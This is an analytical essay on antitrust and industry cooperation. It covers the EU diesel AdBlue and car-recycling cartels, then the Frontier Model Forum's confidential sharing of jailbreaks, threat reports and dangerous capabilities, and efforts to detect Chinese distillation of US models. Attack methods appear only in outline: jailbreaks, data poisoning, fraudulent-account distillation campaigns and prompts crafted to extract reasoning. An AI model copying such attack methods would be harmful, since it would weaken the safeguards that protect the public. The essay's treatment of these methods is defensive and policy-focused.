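Forty years after the smog settlement, three German car makers reached an agreement over diesel exhaust. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), and many diesel cars remove them by injecting a urea solution, known as AdBlue, into the exhaust from a separate tank. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better in some driving conditions, but then the tank needs refilling sooner, or the manufacturer has to fit a larger one, which adds weight and takes up space.

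Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings to develop this system. On 25 June 2009 they agreed to use small tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish text of its official summary. They assumed a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 km, so the tank would hold 8 to 10 litres.

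Tank size divided by range gives average consumption, so an agreement on both also limits how much AdBlue a car can use. For example, a car that used 1.5 litres per 1,000 km to clean its exhaust more thoroughly would empty a 10-litre tank in about 6,700 km. The companies knew they could clean exhaust better than the law required, and they signalled to one another that they would not try to. They also exchanged information on the tank sizes, ranges and expected consumption of individual models.

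The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW €373 million in July 2021. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, paid nothing; it would otherwise have owed €727 million, according to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*. Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act* notes that the Commission relied on the clause of Article 101 that prohibits agreements to limit or control "technical development". The case involved no agreement on prices, costs or quantities.

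The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction "by object", one so likely by its nature to harm competition that an authority need not prove actual effects. This was the first EU cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development, according to DieselNet, and the Commission cut the fines by 20% because it had not punished such a case before.

The companies never introduced the uniform small tank. Their tanks stayed much larger, and in October 2014 they accepted that they could not agree on a common size. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW spokesman Rebstock argued that the talks had no influence on the company's products, most of which had two AdBlue tanks. He also wrote that the car makers held the talks openly, to get oil companies to build a refilling network. The Commission had earlier accused the companies of jointly developing software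 to restrict AdBlue doses and of holding back particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped both charges.

All three companies acknowledged taking part, so there is little doubt that they coordinated. There is much less evidence that the coordination made the air dirtier. But the larger tanks do not prove that air quality was unaffected, because a manufacturer can use a larger tank to give drivers a longer range instead of cleaner exhaust.

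### Talks the Commission left alone

On the day of the decision, the head of the Commission's competition department wrote a letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) listing eight other subjects from the same talks that his department saw no reason to investigate further. The letter gives reasons for each and is unusually specific about where acceptable cooperation ends, though it is not a formal ruling.

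Some of the eight practices made products compatible. The companies standardised the filler neck of the tank so that any AdBlue bottle or pump would fit any car, and they discussed quality standards so that the same fluid would work in all of them. They also discussed how a car should warn its driver to refill. The department doubted that anyone chooses a car for its AdBlue warning, and thought a common warning could help drivers who change cars.

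Other items concerned joint development. The companies built a common software platform for controlling AdBlue doses, but each entered its own data for its own models. They focused their joint work on liquid AdBlue, but each could still develop and sell a different way of removing NOx. They also wrote common specifications for parts. The department accepted these specifications because they set minimum requirements and any company could demand more.

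The companies needed to estimate how much AdBlue drivers would buy, so suppliers could build enough pumps. The department accepted this as long as they shared the data only in anonymous, combined form. It also let them prepare a common position on future emissions laws, provided they did not use it to coordinate their market conduct. This is more permissive than the original American decree.

For several of these items, the department based its reasoning on whether the common element limited how well the system cleaned exhaust. The car makers were allowed to agree on the shape of the AdBlue filler opening, but not on how much AdBlue the car would carry.

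### Silence about recycling

On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 car makers and the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) about €458 million for a cartel over scrapped cars. Mercedes-Benz had reported the cartel and avoided a €35 million fine, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million over end-of-life*, and all the companies admitted taking part. The same day, British authorities imposed more than £77 million in fines for similar conduct, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

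For more than 15 years the companies had coordinated to avoid paying for recycling services. This resembled an ordinary buyers' cartel, whose members save money by jointly refusing to pay a supplier. But the companies had also agreed not to compete in advertising how recyclable their cars were, and to keep quiet about the recycled material in new ones, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel*. *EU fines 15 carmakers $495 million over recycling cartel* reports that they wanted to lower consumer pressure to recycle more.

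ACEA provided a place to meet, and *The Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million over end-of-life vehicle* (Pormeister, 2025) also lists it alongside the car makers as having entered into the agreements. A trade association can therefore be fined as a member of a car makers' cartel even though it sells no cars.

A company that agrees to limit its advertising can still build a more recyclable car, but it has less reason to spend money on one if customers never hear about it. According to the Justice Department staff, the American car makers had a similar rule. In 1962 the AMA's engineers recommended that individual companies publicise only their "activities" against pollution and leave announcements of "solutions" to the association.

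The staff also described a technical report on fuel evaporation that the AMA finished in 1961 but did not clear for release to California officials until 1965. In the report, some cars lost more than 20 times as much fuel vapour as others. The government's expert thought this gap could easily explain why the companies kept the report to themselves, though he was guessing at their motive.

### Fear of being outdone, and the case for moving together

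A company that does only the legal minimum on pollution risks being outdone by a rival. The rival may win customers, as Chrysler did in Los Angeles, or regulators may treat its success as proof that every company could do the same. In 1962, after county officials received some equipment for modifying engines, they urged all the car makers to adopt a similar programme. The fear of being outdone normally pushes companies to improve a technology that few buyers ask for.

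Technical meetings can remove that fear, because engineers learn there what their rivals can build and intend to sell. Once each company trusts the others to stop at the legal limit, it can safely stop there too. Companies can also easily check installation dates and tank sizes when the cars go on sale, so they would soon notice if a rival cheated. Plaintiffs in the Buist lawsuit now allege a pact of this kind to slow AI.

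Companies can also have good reasons to move together. A Ford engineer reportedly said in 1963 that if General Motors and Chrysler did not control their exhaust, Ford could do nothing and still be competitive. A common requirement removes that excuse. AdBlue cars would have been hard to use without standard pumps and bottles, which no manufacturer could have provided alone. Even the AMA's agreed dates may have made some companies act sooner. Scherer testified that members who were not quite ready had to adopt devices earlier than they would have liked, although he accepted that others may have waited for them.

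Whether a common date speeds adoption depends on who sets it and whether companies may adopt earlier. Suppose four companies would be ready to fit a device in 1961, 1962, 1962 and 1964. If they all wait for the slowest, the other three are delayed by a total of seven years. If they all adopt in 1962, the fastest adopts one year later than it would have alone, and the slowest two years earlier. If 1962 is only a deadline, the fastest can still adopt in 1961, so the slowest adopts two years earlier and no company is delayed.

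California's law worked like that deadline. A member of the state board testified that the board was not satisfied with the four outside devices it approved in 1964, but approved them to force the car makers to install their own. The car makers' devices turned out to work better. The companies behind the AMA's 1967 target could have moved sooner. A Ford memo from June 1964 recommended keeping 1967 as "our public posture" while the company prepared for 1966, and Chrysler told a parts supplier that month that it could have its system ready for 1965.

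## The Frontier Model Forum: what its members share and under what rules

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 as a body for AI developers to work together on safety. The White House had asked for something similar in voluntary commitments that the four companies accepted that month. They promised to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards, and to work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards", wording reprinted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). But official encouragement gives companies little legal protection. The US government also encouraged the car makers' joint work on pollution and later sued over it.

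The founders invited other companies to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Meta and Elon Musk's new company xAI did not join at first. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called the Forum "mostly symbolic", since no government could enforce its rules. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, and Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, was not among them.

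### Members, money and control

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it, members' representatives make up its board, and it does not lobby.

In late 2025 the board had one person from each member company. Most worked on policy or public affairs, judging by the job titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Anthropic, for example, sent its head of global affairs and OpenAI its head of national security policy. People in these jobs have less reason to discuss prices or launch dates than sales or product managers, though they may well know the launch dates. Nobody on the board represented customers, smaller developers or the public.

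The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members shared the 2025 figure equally, each paid $500,000, a trivial sum for companies of their size. The annual report doesn't give staff numbers, but $3 million can't pay for a large team. One participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, wanted to know how many people worked at the Forum and whom they answered to. Without those facts, the participant couldn't tell whether it was a powerful, independent body or "just a cheap way to get good PR".

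The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme supported by the four founding companies and several philanthropies. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant paid for a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Regulators, academics and the companies' own safety teams can all use the test. Paying outsiders for research like this carries little risk of collusion, because the companies do not have to share their plans with one another.

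A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer nine months behind the leader could qualify. According to the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for managing those risks, support outside research, and promise at least three years of funding.

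A member must also have internal safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release. Each company runs its own review and decides for itself whether to delay, though the condition could look like an agreement to limit output. The American car makers, by contrast, agreed on common dates for fitting pollution controls.

The published rules include no penalty for a member that stops meeting the conditions. Three of the founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may want a stricter body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that they plan to set up a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Their model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify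 outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

The reports leave unclear what enforcement powers the Authority would have. The power to punish members would address the complaint that the Forum is symbolic, but it would also give rivals a way to punish one another, which is one of the three things a cartel needs.

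### How the 2025 agreement works

The Forum started modestly, by helping to notify researchers at the other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI reported on malicious users. Meanwhile, the members' technical experts and lawyers worked out what else the companies could share. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced that every member had signed an information-sharing agreement (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

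The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and training data that an attacker has tampered with.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A report might describe the suspected attacker, the method, or the technical traces that the attack left behind.
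- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

Members can choose whether to send such information to other members. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine purposes for which recipients may use it. For example, they may use it to improve their safeguards, design tests for dangerous capabilities, or generate artificial training data that teaches a model to avoid a known safety failure. Limits on use are harder to enforce than limits on what companies may send, because engineers who have read a rival's report cannot forget it when they return to other work.

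The exchange is confidential, and in May 2026 it was still open only to the six members. The Forum's founding mandate also included governments and other "relevant stakeholders", but it was still exploring what it might share with governments. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the US government (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

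The Forum shares general lessons with the public. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. In November it released a system for rating cyber jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) likened the system to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The ratings combine four scores: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could deploy it, and how easily someone could discover it. The Forum invited outside comments until 21 December 2026 in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

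In the May brief, the Forum argued that taking part in voluntary sharing should not trigger a legal duty to report to regulators, because such a duty would lead companies to share less. This is probably right, but without that duty, officials can't see what the members tell one another. AI developers can't publish a working jailbreak the way the flooring makers published their statistics, but they could give an official access to the exchange.

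*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with AI models, criticises the Forum's arrangement for lacking government participation and legal protection. It proposes a new information-sharing centre whose members would include the developers, data centre operators and American security agencies. It also proposes an explicit safe harbour for reports of attacks on machine learning, such as data poisoning, because existing protections may not cover these reports.

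### Safeguards and results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 states that the Forum's "legal and technical infrastructure" protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law, but it does not describe that infrastructure. The agreement is not public. In November 2025, Felstead found "very few public details" about how the sharing worked, though the list of permitted uses has since provided some.

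The Forum does not say in its public accounts whether a lawyer checks each report before it goes out, whether Forum staff remove company names, which employees may read the reports, or whether anyone keeps a record that an antitrust authority could inspect. These details matter more than a general assurance of compliance. For example, a report that goes only to a rival's security team is much less useful for planning a product launch than one that reaches its senior managers.

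Meserole asked Congress in June 2026 for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, particularly about the copying of members' models. His request suggests that the Forum thinks the law is unsettled for at least some of the sharing it would like to do, though it does not imply that the existing exchange is unlawful.

According to the February update, members had shared material ranging from collections of jailbreaks to "enhanced safety protocols", which had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the exchange to produce guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum reported concrete improvements at member companies.

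Outsiders can't tell whether the companies exchange warnings every day or a few times a year, because the Forum has not published the number of reports, the number of members that contribute, or an example of an attack that the sharing stopped. The agreement is voluntary, so a company could receive everyone else's warnings and send none of its own without breaking it. Yearly totals of the reports in each category would help outsiders check, and they would be of little use to an attacker.

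Safety protocols do not obviously fit any of the three categories, because a protocol is a way of protecting a model. Sharing a good protocol could make every member's models safer, but it could also weaken the incentive to invent a better one, as the car makers' shared patents did.

### What each category could reveal

Of the kinds of information members share, jailbreak reports raise the least concern about collusion. A report describes which technique worked and what it got the model to do, so rivals can test and fix their own models. It contains nothing about prices and little about future products, unless the affected model is still secret.

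A larger concern is that, under the agreement, six competitors may know about a serious flaw in one company's model while the businesses that depend on the model do not. The Supreme Court objected to a similar imbalance between refiners and buyers at the Sugar Institute. Companies have a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until developers have had time to fix it. But if they also agreed never to disclose one another's flaws, they would be doing what the European car makers did when they agreed to keep quiet about recycled material. There is no sign that the Forum's members have made such a promise, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each published findings about flaws in their own models.

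The framework for rating jailbreaks is meant to help security teams decide what to fix first, and any company can read it and set a higher standard. The ratings could do harm if members agreed to ignore every flaw below a certain score, but the framework contains no such instruction.

Threat reports are mostly technical, but the suspected attacker may also be a developer's customer. Suppose one developer closes an account because it believes the user was planning a cyberattack, then passes the user's name to the other five. If the user is a criminal and all five refuse service, the system has worked. But a security researcher whose tests looked like an attack could lose access to most of the leading models at once. Ordinarily, a customer wrongly rejected by one supplier could go to a competitor. The problem is worse if the suspect is a competing AI company. Members could avoid much of this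 by sharing the technical traces of an attack and letting each company decide which accounts to close.

Sharing information about capabilities of concern carries the most risk. Suppose a developer warns the others that a model it is still testing can break into a well-defended company network without help. The others can then check their own models for the same ability, as intended. They also learn that a stronger model exists, roughly how strong it is, and that it has reached testing, so a release may be only months away. Felstead notes that access to a rival's unreleased models could let a company infer market-sensitive information, and a detailed warning could do the same.

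If developers had secretly agreed to slow down, warnings might also help them check on one another. In the earlier example, collusion survived a detection lag of three months but not four. If rivals learned of a forbidden model only when it came out, six months after its developer began to cheat, the agreement would fail. A warning three months after the cheating began would be early enough to preserve it.

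However, a developer that was breaking such an agreement would have no reason to send the warning, and the Forum's agreement does not require it to. Voluntary reports are therefore a poor way to catch cheats. They are better suited to reassuring rivals, as the sugar refiners did at their meetings. For example, a company could use a safety report to let competitors know that its next model was still far from release.

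Competitors can guess some of this already. Meserole told Congress that recent models had improved roughly as forecast. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the top score on a well-known software engineering test would reach 87% a year later. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. Developers also publish the results of many capability tests when they release a model. The most sensitive parts of an early warning are therefore the developer's identity and the release date, and rivals don't need either to test their own models for the same danger.

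### Companies outside the Forum

A company outside the Forum may hear of a new jailbreak weeks after its competitors, or only when someone uses it. If customers therefore see members' models as safer, sharing gives members a commercial advantage. Exclusion probably hurts developers with small security teams the most, and they would also find it hardest to join. A new member paying the 2025 average would spend $1.5 million over the three-year commitment.

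Open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download and run, face somewhat different obstacles. The Forum does not exclude them for releasing weights, and Meta had released open-weight models before it joined. But a developer cannot fix copies people have already downloaded, so learning of a jailbreak mainly helps it improve its next model. Some companies may also refuse to publicly acknowledge the risks, as the Forum requires, because they think such warnings are exaggerated.

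Companies can also cooperate outside the Forum. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, and one of its executives argued that open development "produces stronger defense". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's business model can help predict its position on open development, as with Nvidia, which benefits from every additional AI model that needs chips. Such an alliance can pool its members' knowledge, but it does not give them the warnings that Forum members share only with each other.

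As of February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. This could help a company such as SpaceXAI but might do little for smaller companies whose models fall short of the frontier. Wider participation would also make collusion harder to sustain, because more companies would have to keep to any understanding. But it would leave fewer outside companies to compete with the participants, as foreign refiners did with the Sugar Institute's members.

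### The Forum's case, and the evidence of collusion

Meserole bases his case for sharing on attacks that are already happening. He told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents throughout their cyberattacks, and that criminals with little skill were selling ransomware written by AI. He was especially worried about small operators in water, energy and health care, which often have weak defenses. An attacker who finds a jailbreak can try it on every company's model, so a developer that doesn't share its fix leaves the public exposed to attacks that use its competitors' models.

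This is a strong argument for sharing vulnerabilities and threats, even though the Forum has published no figures on how much harm it has prevented. The argument is weaker for capabilities of concern. If a new model can break into hospital networks, governments and hospitals need the warning at least as much as rival developers do, and the 2025 agreement does not provide for sharing it with them.

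The Forum can also point out that lawyers helped set the limits of the exchange. This gives some protection, since the Sugar Institute's lawyer helped block talks on controlling output. But the Institute's other practices continued. Lawyers who work for the members can stop the most obvious violations, but they are not independent inspectors.

No public evidence shows that the members have used the Forum to collude on prices, release dates or the pace of development. The Buist lawsuit makes a different claim, that four companies publicly agreed to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The defendants include Musk's company, which is not in the Forum, but not the Forum members Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

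The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would find it hard to detect collusion through a confidential exchange. The Justice Department staff's account of the understandings among American car makers reached the public only through a leak, 16 years after the companies signed their patent agreement.

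## Sharing data about the copying of US models by Chinese companies

In April 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Frontier Model Forum to help catch Chinese competitors copying their models. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), they were sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms of service. A copied model is a security risk because it may lack the original's safeguards, and it is also a cheap competitor. Sharing this data could therefore help the companies protect the public, their profits or both.

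### How copying works and the traces it leaves

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's inner workings. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

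A project of that size would be hard to tell from ordinary use, but some campaigns are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a single account might not attract attention.

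The accounts look more suspicious when viewed together. Anthropic found groups that shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. It traced some of them through network addresses and through request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but Anthropic received variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Step-by-step reasoning is valuable training material, so some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

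Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers there buy access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with other customers' requests. Resellers also spread their traffic across several AI companies and cloud providers, and this is the main practical reason for the companies to pool data. Suppose each company investigates any payment card that appears on ten or more accounts. A reseller that uses one card for eight accounts at each of three companies stays under every company's limit, even though the card appears on 24 accounts in total.

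### What the companies share

The companies have published little about what they exchange. Anthropic said in February that it was giving "technical indicators" to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, and that industry partners had confirmed some of its findings from their own platforms. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without revealing it. But an ordinary hash changes completely if the sender alters one word, so it would miss many of the prompt variations Anthropic described.

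Antitrust doubts seem to have limited the exchange. Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee in June that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Its members had not discussed how to counter it at all, according to Hendrix's transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). Bloomberg's report likewise mentions only detection.

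The law may not require so much caution. The Just Security article blames antitrust fears for the lack of joint action, but its authors helped develop the idea behind the Banks-Schiff bill, which would protect such cooperation. They also concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may contribute. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

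The Forum's members also disagree about distillation. In July, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter with Nvidia, Dell and Hugging Face that called distillation an essential technique and urged policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection. Meta released a model the next month and highlighted its own use of distillation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The Forum's members would find it hard to agree on a joint policy of punishing distillers.

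### A security threat and a cheap competitor

In his written testimony, Meserole argued that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Hackers working for a foreign state could then use the copy against American infrastructure. If the copy's developer lets anyone download it, criminals can use it too, and nobody can monitor what they do with it. Meserole also told the subcommittee that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months while a large distillation industry emerged, and he doubted that this was a coincidence.

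The evidence for the security argument is mixed. American agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Yet an evaluation involving the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Fable was the more restricted of Anthropic's two leading models, which may explain part of the gap. Still, K3's results suggest that a developer can copy a strong model's output on a large scale without acquiring its most dangerous abilities.

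The commercial threat is easier to see. At the June hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, said that Chinese models cost a fraction as much to run and were good enough for most of what an ordinary business needs. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and expects to sell 500 trillion tokens (the small units of text AI companies charge for). To break even, it must charge $3 per million tokens, with $2 covering training and, say, $1 covering running costs. A rival that copies the model for $50 million, sells as many tokens and has the same running costs can break even at $1.10, a price the original developer can't match for long.

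Stopping the copying would keep prices up, but it would also preserve an incentive to develop the next model. The car makers' shared patents weakened that kind of incentive, and protecting it is partly a concern of competition law. The companies could therefore defend action against copying partly as a benefit to competition, which they could not do if they argued only from safety.

The companies' rules don't separate commercial motives from safety ones. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept training on another company's outputs as long as the resulting model won't compete with that company commercially. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. A competing copy therefore breaks the rules even if it keeps every safeguard, and the rules may allow a dangerous copy made purely for research.

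### The September advisory and the Chinese reply

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The three US security agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They said DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the data acquired this way. They recommended that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers compare activity across their platforms.

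The advisory supports the claim that copying is widespread, but parts of it are imprecise. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1's release. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but then the stated dates are wrong. The agencies also say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

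Many of the skills that the agencies list, such as legal work, creative writing and customer service, have obvious commercial value and little to do with weapons or hacking. Software engineering, which also appears repeatedly, is harder to classify because a model that writes good code may also be good at finding flaws to attack.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. US Commerce Department officials had already raised the matter privately with Chinese officials in Chengdu that July. According to a US official familiar with the talks, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

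The White House accepts the first part of that defense. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying. The two governments therefore disagree mainly about where acceptable use ends. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly, and thought this explained why American companies had turned to lobbying instead of suing.

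They also disagree about how much copying matters. The US official told Reuters that Washington considered copying the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Kratsios himself has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as defenses improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

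### Warning rivals and refusing customers

American courts have long accepted that competitors may warn one another about fraud. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had told one another about builders who signed contracts with several makers for the same job, then took more cement than the job required when prices rose. The Supreme Court allowed this because the information helped prevent fraud and left each maker free to decide how to respond. A report that a group of accounts shares a payment card and a false address serves much the same purpose.

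A joint decision to refuse a customer is harder to defend. A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone, or to deal only on certain terms. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, so the legal risk comes from the agreement. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court has reserved the per se rule mainly for boycotts in which companies with market power, or control over something their competitors need, cut competitors off from supplies or customers without a plausible efficiency reason. Courts judge most other boycotts under the rule of reason. The facts of an older case, *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), are uncomfortably similar to distillation. Dress makers had jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court ruled against them and held that the copying would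 not justify the boycott even if it was unlawful.

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discover from shared account data that one reseller has hundreds of false accounts at each company. Anthropic checks its own records and closes the accounts that day. Google does the same a week later. OpenAI asks the reseller to identify its customers and blocks it when it refuses. The reseller has lost all three suppliers, but each company acted on its own evidence and for its own reasons. Without proof of an agreement, the reseller would probably lose a boycott claim.

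Now suppose that, on a call, the three agree to block the reseller and promise that none will restore its access until the others consent. They have given up the freedom that protected the cement makers. Their purpose is to keep a competing developer from getting something it needs, and if they supply most of the leading models, the reseller can't easily replace them. Its honest customers also lose access. The companies could reply that the reseller broke their terms and that copying discourages investment, so a court might apply the rule of reason. They would still have to explain why three separate decisions wouldn't have been enough.

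A similar problem arises from the agencies' suggestion that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. The Next Web warns that an innocent customer could receive worse answers without knowing it. If one company makes that mistake, the customer may notice that a competitor's model works better and switch. If several companies agree on whose answers to alter, the customer can no longer detect the problem by comparing their models.

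An article in Just Security describes a still more ambitious plan. Developers could at first release their strongest models only to trusted partners, which would delay copying. But a Chinese developer needs access to only one of several similarly strong models, so the plan would fail unless all the leading American companies held back. The article acknowledges that holding back together could look like an output restraint and therefore risk per se illegality.

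### Telling security from self-protection

The companies' records could show what the sharing is for. A security team needs payment details, network addresses and examples of suspicious prompts. It has little use for the prices customers pay or how much they spend with each company. That information would help sales staff see where a rival was offering discounts. In practice, security and commercial information can overlap. The agencies recommend watching for subscribers who use far more than their fee would normally cover, which can reveal distillation but also catches resellers who turn flat-rate subscriptions into cheap access. The Sugar Institute's members were similarly interested in brokers who could hide price cuts.

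The companies' actions after a warning could also help show whether they are deciding independently. If they investigate separately, they should sometimes reach different conclusions, so some accounts should stay open at one company after another has closed them. Identical lists of blocked customers would be suspicious, though strong evidence of fraud could also lead all the companies to the same decision. Messages promising to act together, or a company blocking a customer its own investigators had cleared, would be much better evidence of an agreement.

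Prices are weaker evidence of motive. If the sharing reduces copying, prices for coding and other heavily copied skills may fall more slowly than prices for skills that Chinese models have not matched. The difference would show how much the protection cost customers, but it would appear even if every participant cared only about security.

The companies' choice of targets could also help show whether security is their priority. If it is, they should concentrate on copying that transfers dangerous abilities or strips out safeguards, and pass the evidence to officials as well as to one another. If an American start-up distilled a frontier model, kept its safeguards and sold the result at half the price, the model's developer could enforce its own terms, but security would not explain why the developer's rivals needed the start-up's account details.

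## Joint safety commitments and joint tests, 2023 to 2026

The leading developers report suspicious accounts to one another, and since 2023 they have also made joint public promises about the precautions they will take with their own models. Governments brought the companies together for most of these promises, which had no legal force when they were made.

### From the White House to Seoul and back

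In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to join a forum, share safety information and let outsiders try to break their models before release. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Other promises covered watermarks for AI-generated content and research on risks such as bias and weapons of mass destruction. The companies had no legal obligation to comply, as Longterm Wiki notes. The White House recruited more companies in September 2023 and announced in July 2024 that Apple had also signed (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

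The companies intended these commitments to last until regulation covered largely the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, so the 2023 commitments formally remain in effect, although the administration that obtained them left office in January 2025.

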